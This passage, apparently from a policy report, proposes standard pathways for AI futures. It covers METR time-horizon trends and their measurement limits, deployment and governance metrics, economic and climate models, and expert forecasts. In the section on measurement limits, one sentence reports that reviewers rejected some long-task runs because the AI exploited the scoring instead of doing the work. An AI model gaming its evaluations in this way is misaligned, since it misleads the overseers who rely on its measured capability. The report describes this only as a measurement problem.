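The Government Office for Science reports that the horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one about every three months. The OECD's Progress Continues scenario uses a doubling time of seven months, which is METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of starting date. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also put GPT-4's time horizon at 4 minutes, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. From that date, the same 180-fold increase took 35 months, a doubling time of 4.7 months. Analysts could reasonably choose either starting date, and so report different doubling times from the same data.

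METR has since updated its measurements with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the update's main figures: systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have reached a horizon of about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

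The table extends each rate to December 2030, assuming a 40-hour work week and a 2,000-hour work year. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how AI coding agents affect the software business, uses the same conversions.

| Starting value | Doubling time | Horizon in December 2030 | In work years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 7 months | 3,700 hours | 1.9 |
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 62,000 hours | 31 |
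| 12 hours, February 2026 | 3 months | 7.9 million hours | 4,000 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 7 months | 5,100 hours | 2.6 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 500,000 hours | 250 |

Projections from the newest figures at the two rates differ about a hundredfold by the end of 2030. A team studying AI fraud with the slow rate would assume that AI systems can do tasks that take one person two or three years. With the fast rate, it would assume they can do tasks that take one person 250 years, though it is unclear whether a task of that length is a meaningful measure.

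So far the slow rule has done badly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes applying the long-run rate in January 2026, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of the year. She raised her own median guess to 24 hours. By November the figure was around 40 hours. But the February and November figures imply a doubling time of about five months, which matches neither rule. METR also changed its set of tasks between those dates, so a pathway should not be based on the growth rate between the two figures.

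*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports METR's estimate of the growth rate more strongly than its estimate of the level. The reanalysis varied how human task times enter the calculation, for example by including failed attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every case. Including failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

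Over four years, however, the small error matters as much as the large one. Lengthening the 3.6-month doubling time by 10 percent cuts the 2030 figure from 500,000 hours to about 210,000, again by a factor of more than two. The check also covers only uncertainty about human times, so it can't be used to determine whether the trend of the past two years or the trend since 2019 is the better guide.

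### Where hours stop being a useful unit

The measurement stops being reliable long before 2030. In May 2026 METR added a notice that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR (2026) had reported that 31 tasks in the set were at least 8 hours long, and that it had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the length of the other 26. With so few long tasks, a few successes can change the result a lot. The 95 percent interval for the 12-hour figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is more than a year of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

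Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, because the AI had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. The new task set has longer tasks, but according to Faisal, most of its human completion times are estimates too.

More money would let METR time people on longer tasks, but only up to a point. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. For a task that takes a work year, or about 2,000 hours, it would have to employ four specialists for a year, and at the current rate the horizon would grow tenfold while they worked. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon would pass 2,000 hours in July 2028 under the fast rule and in early 2030 under the slow one. After that, METR could hardly time people on tasks long enough to measure the horizon.

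Task length also stops being a meaningful measure for very long tasks. METR counts only coherent work that can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. Airliners and operating systems take thousands of person-years, but large teams build them in parallel, so they aren't examples of a task that would take one person 4,000 years. A pathway could give task length in hours up to about one work year and leave the column blank beyond that. A blank would be less misleading than an entry of 7.9 million hours, and researchers would have to say what they think such a system could do.

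Even within the measurable range, the same multiple in task length can represent different gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set was for AI systems and compared this with how long the tasks take humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may help explain why a trend that starts at 4 minutes looks so steep.

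### Tests and ordinary work

A longer time horizon on METR's tasks doesn't translate directly into more useful work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google published on their internal tasks. At 80 percent success, the trend-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives Naam's figures for these internal horizons as about 16 and 9 minutes.

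The ratios are less reliable than they look. Naam inferred horizons from another index instead of comparing two METR measurements, and some of the tasks employees give an AI may be impossible for anyone. But the direction seems right. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones, and METR has found that AI results drop substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

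METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing a test of AI systems that its own researchers could use. According to Faisal, its staff found none of the AI-designed tests good enough, although the best improved from "clearly below the bar" to borderline within a year. Staff can grade this sort of progress, but nobody yet knows how to convert the grades into hours. Economists modelling office jobs therefore need a different capability column from researchers modelling cyberattacks, where a computer can often check whether the attack worked.

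### Replacing tests as they wear out

When the best systems pass nearly everything in a test, their scores no longer show which is better, a problem researchers call saturation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, find that leading benchmarks (standard tests of AI) often saturate within two years of release. Test answers also leak into training data, which raises scores without any gain in ability. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month and questions that outsiders never see. At least one generation of tests would become outdated during a pathway to 2030, so the pathway's designers can't define capability as a score on any single test.

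A composite index avoids this problem by linking many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test's difficulty and each system's ability together. For example, system A might pass most of an old test and little of a new one, while system B passes all of the old test and half of the new one. The method can use results like these to place both tests on one scale, but only if enough systems take both. Test-makers can then drop the old test without breaking the series.

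Epoch AI's index uses a unit that has no meaning outside the index. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR ties its measure to human time and gets an interpretable number from a narrow set of tasks, while Epoch AI gives up that tie to combine many benchmarks. Someone modelling fraud can make limited use of "tasks that take a person 12 hours", but can't use an index value until somebody works out which frauds a system with that score can commit.

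A pathway should probably include both the index and the time horizon. The index would provide the long series, and the time horizon would help readers interpret it where METR can still measure one. Both would need version numbers. Metavert notes that the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was first reported as about 14.5 hours, then became 12 after METR corrected a calculation error. Two papers written a month apart could have used different values for the same system on the same test.

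### Deployment

Deployment can be measured in several good units, but each captures only part of what risk researchers need. Users are the easiest to count. The Government Office for Science reports that ChatGPT went from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025, which is two doublings in about 16 months. Three more at the same pace would give 6.4 billion users by the end of 2027, more than the roughly 6 billion people who were online in 2025. User growth therefore has to slow, and a designer has to choose when it slows and at what ceiling. Having a ceiling does at least keep two pathways from differing a hundredfold.

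ChatGPT is also only one product, and adding up every company's users would count many people twice. User counts don't measure how much each person uses AI, so someone who asks for a single recipe counts the same as someone who has agents working all week.

Estimates of the share of firms that use AI depend heavily on whom the surveyors ask and what they count. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20 percent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. In a McKinsey survey the same year, 88 percent of respondents said that their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. The consultancy's respondents came from around the world, many worked for large companies, and use in a single department was enough to count. Both figures can be right, but teams that choose different ones as their starting value would recreate the problem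 that a shared pathway is meant to solve.

Revenue is a closer measure of real use, because people don't usually keep paying for something they never use. The Government Office for Science reports that revenues at OpenAI and Anthropic were growing several-fold a year. But falling prices can hide growth in use. If a company cuts its price by three quarters and its customers use four times as much, its revenue stays the same. A pathway should therefore record prices alongside revenue, or directly measure the work done, for example by counting tokens, the pieces of words that language models process.

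For many risks, the most important part of deployment is how much AI systems may do without human approval, which has no standard unit. One candidate is the share of consequential actions, such as payments, software changes or messages to customers, that an AI system takes before anyone has looked at them. The designers would have to define "consequential" and decide whether an action counts as looked at when a manager clicks "approve" two hundred times an hour. Access figures can't replace this measure because they don't show what the systems are allowed to do. A bank may give every employee an AI assistant but let none of the assistants move money, while a small online shop may let one agent handle all its refunds.

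### Governance

Laws are public, so a researcher can establish today's starting value more exactly than for any of the other quantities. Much of the content of laws can be recorded in a table.

| Feature | What a coder can record | What needs a narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Whether developers need approval, and above what threshold | How often the regulator refuses |
| Audits | How often they take place, and who chooses the auditor | Whether auditors see what matters |
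| Chip controls | Which chips need a licence, and for which countries | Smuggling, exceptions and deals between governments |
| Treaties | Members, limits and inspection rights | Whether members comply when it hurts |

Coding a policy as yes or no loses a lot of detail. In April 2025 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, and that summer the government agreed to allow sales again. A variable for "chip controls in force" would have stayed at "yes" while the supply of chips to Chinese companies changed twice. Recording the most powerful chip that a Chinese company can legally buy would have shown both changes.

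A rule can also come to cover more developers without anyone amending it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. If training runs of all sizes grow fourfold a year, a developer whose runs are a sixty-fourth of that size will reach the threshold in three years. So even a pathway that holds the law fixed needs the compute column to show which developers the law covers each year.

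Company rules are harder to code than they look, because people can disagree about whether a company has reached a threshold even when the threshold is numerical. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which is met when progress in its systems runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) considered the same policy alongside an outside assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. AI researchers could handle such cases as political scientists do, by having two people code each document separately and publishing how often they agree.

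Governance has no growth rule. The number of audit laws in 2026 does not determine the number in 2029, because legislatures act in steps and sometimes repeal laws. The Government Office for Science notes that US policy moved from putting safety first to putting growth first, and no trend line would have predicted that change. A pathway can only assume dated events, such as a licensing law in 2028, and explain them in a narrative. Those events could go into separate packages, like the shared policy assumptions in climate research.

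### Readiness, and the data that companies keep

The ranking of the four trends depends partly on how far ahead the pathway extends. After one year, doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months give time horizons that differ by a factor of three, which is tolerable in a scenario set that researchers revise every few months. By the end of 2030 the factor is about a hundred. For short pathways, capability ranks second, ahead of deployment, because METR publishes its method, code and most of its data, while no such series exists for autonomy. For a pathway to 2030, capability and deployment are closer to tied.

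| Rank | Quantity | Ready to standardise | Not ready | What mainly companies know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compute | Training FLOP, chip stocks, electricity | The split between training and running systems | Exact size of their newest training runs |
| 2 | Capability | Time horizon for a year or so ahead, composite index | Judgement, messy work, anything beyond a work year | Results for unreleased systems |
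| 3 | Deployment | Users, revenue, firms under one agreed definition | Autonomy | Logs of what agents do and who approves it |
| 4 | Governance | The laws in force | Enforcement and any growth rule | How they apply their own safety rules |

The last column shows a serious obstacle, especially for capability. Metavert reports that METR judged that the companies' internal systems in early 2026 probably had 50% horizons of at least 16 hours, when public systems were at about 12. A pathway has to specify whether it describes public or internal systems. Public systems are the right choice for studying fraud by ordinary criminals, but a study of what might go wrong inside a laboratory needs internal ones, whose starting value is partly a guess.

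How much AI speeds up AI research matters even more, because it could change how all the other trends grow. Sarma and colleagues think the laboratories are best placed to track it and want them to do so in a standard format. They also understand why no company would want to go first, since the figures could help rivals or attract regulators. The best outside assessment so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, the main result is that Anthropic's progress over the past year was about twice as fast as in the year before, measured on an internal version of Epoch AI's index. The public version of the assessment omits METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing speed-up to AI.

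Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers. This is a fair concern, and arguably a safety one, but the redactions leave pathway designers with one published ratio from one company and no way to check it. OpenAI and Google have released more about how AI performs on their employees' work, so some disclosure is evidently possible. The companies could give exact figures to an independent body that publishes ranges. They could also release the figures after six months, but a quantity that doubles every 3.6 months would have roughly tripled by then.

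## Models and expert forecasts that start from a stated AI future

A pathway is useful only if people can work out what would follow from it. Several teams have tried to do this with AI futures they defined themselves. Three recent economic models take an AI path as input and estimate growth, jobs or carbon emissions. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) instead asked 560 people what would happen to the American economy if AI progress were slow, moderate or rapid.

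### From a share of tasks to an unemployment rate

Korinek and colleagues, who wrote their paper for the AI company Anthropic's research institute, start from the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects. Their middle scenario, "substantial change", reaches GDP in 2030 in four steps:

1. AI affects 30 percent of tasks, and people use it on 40 percent of the occasions when those tasks come up. AI therefore plays a part in 0.30 × 0.40 = 12 percent of all work.
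2. It makes that work about 57 percent more productive, which is 0.45 on the model's logarithmic scale. Multiplying gives 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.054.
3. Labour earns 60 percent of income, so the economy produces about 0.6 × 0.054 = 3.2 percent more from the same workers and capital.
4. Automation makes capital more profitable, so people supply more of it. The capital stock ends up 13.8 percent larger than it would have been without AI, which brings the gain in GDP to 8.3 percent.

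The model divides workers into two groups, and AI affects only the group in cognitive occupations, such as management, teaching, sales and office work, which is about 62 percent of workers. When AI takes over tasks, employers need fewer cognitive workers. Employers would keep most of them if wages dropped at once, but in the model wages move only halfway to their new level each year, so some workers lose their jobs. They then look for work mainly in other occupations, where a former software engineer has a much harder time finding a job than an electrician does. Unemployment rises when cognitive occupations shed workers faster than the rest of the economy hires them.

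| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions* | | | |
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a human | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *Results* | | | |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
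| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The first three rows describe AI, and the next two describe how disruptive it is for workers. The scenarios also differ in how easily people change occupation, a feature of the labour market. Because these assumptions change together, the table can't show how much of the rise in unemployment comes from better AI.

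Korinek and colleagues give an example in which workers as a group can gain or lose from the same AI, depending on the economic assumptions. They keep AI's reach, use and productivity gain as in the substantial scenario, but adopt the extreme scenario's assumptions about disruption and make capital scarce. GDP is still 7.2 percent higher than without AI. But workers' total income, which was 1.4 percent higher in the original substantial scenario, is now lower by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP.

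Their other checks support the same conclusion. In the extreme scenario, the gain in GDP ranges from 21 to 43 percent depending on how readily investors supply capital, and the average wage ranges from 9 percent below its level without AI to 30 percent above. If cognitive wages adjust immediately, they fall by 42 percent and 2.6 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. If wages adjust very slowly, they end up slightly higher than without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. Economists disagree about how fast wages adjust, and no amount of information about AI would settle the question.

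The model leaves out recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, though many AI researchers consider this process decisive. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public guide to the scenarios, even describes the extreme scenario as "likely driven by recursively self-improving AI systems". Korinek and colleagues instead set the productivity gains by assumption. Faster discovery of new ideas adds less than 1 percent to productivity by 2030 even in the extreme scenario, and they acknowledge that this figure is probably a lower bound. The simplification is workable for studying how a fast path would affect jobs, but readers can't use the model to judge whether that path is likely.

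The team also used the model to convert the public's expectations about AI into estimates of GDP. They asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, and how much people would use it. They then ran the model on the responses of the 3,259 people who had answered every necessary question. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of results ran from 3 to 19 percent. The model puts these people's different views of AI into a common unit, even though most of them have probably never forecast GDP.

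### Compute as a result

Korinek and colleagues choose an AI path as an input, whereas *GATE*, Epoch AI's 2025 model, calculates the path. In the model, a planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, research and other investment, aiming to make people as well off as possible over time. More chips and better algorithms allow larger training runs, which let AI do more tasks. That raises output, so the planner has more to invest in chips.

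The conversion from compute to automated tasks depends on two numbers that nobody knows. One is the compute needed to automate every task, after allowing for better algorithms. The other is how far below that level AI starts to take over more tasks. Once compute passes that starting point, each tenfold increase automates an equal share of the tasks that remained at that point.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI already does 10 percent of tasks and that full automation needs 10^36 FLOP. If the share of tasks AI can do starts rising at 10^30 FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute adds 90 ÷ 6 = 15 percentage points, so at 10^33 FLOP AI can do 10 + 3 × 15 = 55 percent of tasks. If the share only starts rising at 10^33 FLOP, AI still does 10 percent at that level. Two teams could therefore use all the same compute figures from a pathway and describe very different economies.

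Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* reports that growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent a year, and that investment in compute may exceed a tenth of world output. With the default settings, the model's planner immediately puts 20 percent of world output, nearly 20 trillion dollars a year, into AI. For comparison, Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent about 448 billion dollars on capital investment in 2025. Epoch AI calls the 20 percent figure unrealistic and recommends using the model for the general pattern rather than precise numbers.

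The model makes growth too fast by treating software as a perfect substitute for human workers in every task, although many tasks would also need robots. It also leaves out anything AI might do for research outside chips and algorithms, which makes growth too slow. Because a planner makes all the decisions, the model has no wages, prices or competing companies, so it can't project how workers' pay would change.

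GATE has more than forty parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, and few readers will have an informed view on all of them. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model, found some of its assumptions controversial but argued that writing them down gives people "a starting point to argue about", which is also the purpose of a reference pathway.

### AI growth in a climate model

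Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to DICE, a well-known integrated assessment model of climate change. They found no agreed path for AI's economic effect, so they used two historical comparisons as lower and upper bounds. In the lower bound, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information and communications technology did, and in the upper bound it brings a new industrial revolution.

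| With little climate policy, in 2100 | No AI | Like earlier information technology | Like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person | 1.8% a year | 2.1% a year | 4.1% a year |
| Emissions (billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year) | 62 | 76 | 111 |
| Warming | 3.4 °C | 3.5 °C | 4.2 °C |

Data centres account for only part of the extra emissions. In the industrial-revolution case, computing adds about 40 billion tonnes a year by 2100, and a richer, more automated economy adds another 21 billion. AI applications that save energy reduce the total by roughly 12 billion. The damage from the extra warming and the cost of cutting emissions together cancel about a quarter of AI's economic benefit.

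The claim in the paper's title holds only under weak climate policy. With the carbon tax that DICE calculates as best, climate costs cancel about 1 percent of the benefit in the industrial-revolution case and under 4 percent in the other. Ye and colleagues also start from a very high emissions path, which they call business as usual. Even without AI, its emissions in 2100 exceed the 55 billion tonnes of CMIP7's High scenario, in which governments roll back climate policy, assuming the two figures cover roughly the same gases. If they had started from CMIP7's Medium scenario, with 34 billion tonnes, the same AI growth would probably have added less warming, because each unit of output would have produced less carbon.

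### Could two of these models run on the same path?

No two of the three models could do so today unless somebody first converted the inputs. The models differ in which quantities they assume and which they produce as results.

| | Korinek and colleagues | *GATE* | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place and period | United States, to 2030 | World, over decades | World, to 2100 |
| Compute | Part of general capital | Result | AI capital, with no figure in FLOP |
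| Capability | Assumption | Result | No separate measure |
| Deployment | Assumption | Result | No separate measure |
| Governance | None | Optional limits and taxes on compute | Carbon taxes and warming limits |

GATE and the model by Korinek and colleagues are the easiest to connect, since both use the share of tasks automated. A researcher could enter GATE's yearly figures into the other model to get unemployment. But GATE counts all tasks, including physical ones, whereas Korinek and colleagues cover only cognitive work, which is 62 percent of the total. GATE also has no figure for new human tasks, so the researcher would have to invent one. Entering outside figures into GATE is harder. Users can put a ceiling on training runs, but prescribing compute for every year would override the investment decisions that the model was built to study.

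Growth rates could connect the economic models to the climate model, but matching scenarios by their labels would be misleading. The climate study's upper bound is its "industrial revolution" case, and its per-person growth of 4.1 percent is slower than the growth Korinek and colleagues call "substantial". The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one describes a single year of rapid change and the other a long-run rate. Even so, matching "industrial revolution" with "extreme" would be a large error.

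Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) use a fourth set of assumptions in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, which analyses their own long-term scenarios for the United States.

Climate modellers had an easier start because most of their models already took population and income as inputs. The nearest equivalent in AI economics is the share of work in which AI takes part. Korinek and colleagues estimate from records of how people use Anthropic's AI system, Claude, that AI affected 14 percent of tasks in mid-2026. They also assume, citing Census Bureau surveys of firms, that people used AI a tenth of the times they did those tasks. Multiplying these figures gives a rough starting value of 1.4 percent of all work.

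Even this measure needs a fixed definition. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), or almost half of today's cognitive work, according to the working paper's abstract. Both figures are right, because 30 percent of all work is 48 percent of cognitive work.

### How wording moves forecasts

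Forecasters face the same trouble with definitions. The best-known example is a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and co-authors asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would reach two milestones. Sarma and colleagues, in their review of forecasting methods for RAND, report median forecasts of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor", a gap of 69 years.

Respondents estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they could do the same for every occupation. Sarma and colleagues say the second milestone requires AI to be in use across the economy as well as capable, but the questionnaire told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both. Since occupations consist of tasks, anyone who took both definitions literally should have given similar dates. Most of the gap between the dates seems to have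 come from how people pictured the two questions. Rewording a question about a single milestone also moved the answers by 10 to 15 years.

These dates are a poor guide to what AI researchers expect today. They were unstable even then: compared with a survey one year earlier, the median date had moved forward by 13 years for the first milestone and by 48 years for the second. But the wording effect still matters to anyone writing a pathway. If "AI can do all office tasks" and "AI can do all office jobs" produce answers decades apart, a capability column needs examples and units, and the designers should test the wording on users before release.

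Sarma and colleagues distinguish between forecasts of what AI can do, how widely people use it and how far it transforms society. They conclude that mixing these up explains some of the disagreement. But they also find that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so clearer terms would not remove all of the disagreement.

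### Three futures for every forecaster

Answering a question such as "How fast will the economy grow?" requires two forecasts, one of AI progress and one of its effects. Suppose an economist gives rapid AI progress a 10 percent chance and expects 8 percent growth if it happens and 2.2 percent if it doesn't. Her overall forecast is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2.2, or about 2.8 percent. A colleague gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance but expects only 3.5 percent growth if it happens and 2.3 percent if it doesn't. His overall forecast is also about 2.8 percent, even though they disagree about how likely rapid progress is and how much it would affect growth.

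Karger and colleagues separated the two parts by giving all respondents the same three descriptions of AI in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, worked with the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago on the project. Respondents included 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 forecasters with excellent track records, and 401 members of the public.

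In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of the five-day jobs, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The table shows what the economists expected for 2030, with the average in the first row and medians in the rest.

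| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this scenario | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Growth in output per hour | 2.0% a year | 2.5% a year | 3.2% a year |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 8% | 13% | 24% |
| Unemployment | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Workers' share of output | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% |

These effects are far smaller than those in the most extreme economic model. In the rapid scenario, economists expect GDP to grow by 3.3 percent a year over the five years to 2030. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, GDP grows by an average of nearly 8 percent a year over the same period, and unemployment is twice as high as the economists expect.

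Karger and colleagues split the disagreement among economists into its sources, as climate researchers did with their model results. It came mainly from different beliefs about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI will improve. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham's earlier argument that the dispute is about AI, not economics. But the survey's scenarios describe what AI can do and leave adoption open, so disagreement about adoption counts as disagreement about economic effects. The results therefore don't show whether the two groups of economists disagree about how much people will use AI or about what happens when they do. Economists explaining why capable AI might bring only modest growth most often cited slow and uneven adoption, so some of the disagreement might have disappeared if the scenarios had fixed adoption too.

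Giving economists the same AI future did not make their growth forecasts more alike. When they forecast growth up to 2030 without a scenario, their combined 10th-to-90th percentile range ran from 0.7 to 4.6 percent a year. When they assumed rapid AI progress, it ran from 1.2 to 6.4 percent. Most economists consider rapid progress unlikely, so their disagreement about its effects hardly shows in the forecasts they make without a scenario.

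The sample is small and self-selected. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and kept 121, and the economists who took part were younger and less cited than those invited. Each scenario also bundles several abilities, so a respondent who expects AI to make brilliant discoveries while robots still struggle to do the dishes has to pick the scenario that fits best overall.

The survey closed in February 2026, so its probabilities predate AI's run of mathematical results and METR's longer time horizons. The answers about what would follow from rapid progress should stay useful for longer, because they don't depend on how likely that progress is. Pathway designers could therefore keep conditional estimates for several years while replacing the probabilities every few months. New probabilities could come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys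 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers every month over three years.

### Agreed milestones, different dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", defines its milestones more carefully than most forecasters. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition is precise, but companies are unlikely to face that choice openly.

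Forecast dates change even when the definition stays the same. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, gives slightly earlier dates still.

The dates also differ from person to person. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the group's forecasters expects the Automated Coder sooner than Eli Lifland, another member, but expects AI that beats top experts at nearly everything later than Lifland does. The forecaster first gave a different comparison, then withdrew it and admitted that these views weren't very stable. A reader asked for the forecaster's value for each adjustable parameter in the group's model, which would show which assumption produces the difference.

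The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from November 2026, made a much larger change. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a lot. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Later that month, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median forecast for full automation.

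The 13-year gap between those dates makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because replacing AI researchers is a much narrower achievement than automating all work. Two other forecasts are easier to compare. The AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The comparison is imperfect because his figure covers only one route to such AI, but the two forecasts still disagree, since his is lower despite allowing an extra year.

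Erdil also started the GATE project, whose results include some of the fastest growth in the economic literature. His later dates don't contradict that work. As Epoch AI explains in the model's documentation, GATE's results depend on its assumptions and are not the institute's own forecasts. Taking them for Erdil's opinion would be the same mistake as taking RCP8.5 for a prediction, as some people did.

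### What a common path would settle

Shared units would remove the simplest confusions. If a pathway stated, for each year, the share of all American work that involves AI, readers could compare papers without first checking what "a third" or "an industrial revolution" meant in each one.

Many arguments would also no longer depend on dates. Kokotajlo and Erdil could both estimate unemployment in a world where AI takes part in 30 percent of work, even if one expects that world to arrive many years earlier than the other does. Karger and colleagues have already shown that people can answer such questions about futures they consider unlikely.

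Researchers who use the same AI pathway could still disagree about the economics. Two teams with different views on how easily investors supply capital would report different GDP gains from the same pathway, but readers would know that the difference didn't come from different assumptions about AI.

A shared path can also fix assumptions that some researchers need to test. Whether AI research will speed itself up is central to the dispute between the AI Futures Project and Erdil, and setting a capability figure for each year up to 2030 means assuming an answer. That does no harm in a study of fraud or unemployment, but researchers who study the speed-up itself need a model like GATE, which starts from today's values and doesn't fix later capability in advance.

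Much of this could be tested with few resources. Korinek and colleagues and Epoch AI have put interactive versions of their models online, so a small team could try to run both up to 2030 with AI doing the same share of cognitive work. The Forecasting Research Institute could give half of its panel a scenario that fixes only capability, and the other half the same scenario with adoption fixed as well. If the second group's growth forecasts were much closer together than the first group's, designers would know that a deployment column is worth defining.

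## What a set of AI pathways could look like, and the case for and against

The economic modellers and the survey designers each had to invent their own AI futures, and the published scenario sets lack most of the numbers that modellers need. A more useful set would be small, numerical and quick to replace. The design below is only an illustration. It starts from METR's task-length figure of about 40 hours for November 2026, and most of its other numbers are made up.

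### Nine cells for two years

Combining three paths for compute and capability with three packages of rules gives nine combinations. The paths stop at the end of 2028 because projections of how long a task AI can complete soon differ too much to serve as a common assumption.

| Path | Largest training run | Task length doubles every | Task length, December 2027 | Task length, December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
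| Slow | Doubles each year | 12 months | 85 hours | 170 hours |
| Middle | Grows fourfold each year | 7 months | 145 hours | 480 hours |
| Fast | Grows sixfold each year | 3.6 months | 490 hours | Blank (over 2,000 hours) |

Task length here means METR's 50% time horizon for public systems. The two faster doubling times are METR's estimates for 2019 to 2025 and for recent systems. Fourfold and sixfold are the ends of the range Sarma and colleagues give for yearly growth in training compute since 2010. Pairing fast compute growth with fast capability growth is a simplification, since better algorithms could speed up progress without larger training runs.

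The packages differ in what AI may do without human approval. Under Current Rules, the laws in force on the release date stay unchanged. Under Supervision, a person must approve every large payment, software change or message to customers before an AI system carries it out. Under Rollback, governments repeal such rules and companies decide for themselves.

Each cell also needs a deployment rule. In this design, the amount of work people hand to AI (set to 1 in 2026) grows by half each year on the Slow path, doubles on the Middle path and triples on the Fast path. The share of consequential actions that AI takes without prior approval starts at 10 percent. Under Current Rules it rises by 5, 10 or 20 percentage points a year, depending on the path. Rollback doubles those increases, and Supervision keeps the share at 10 percent. "Unattended use" is the amount of work handed to AI multiplied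 by this share.

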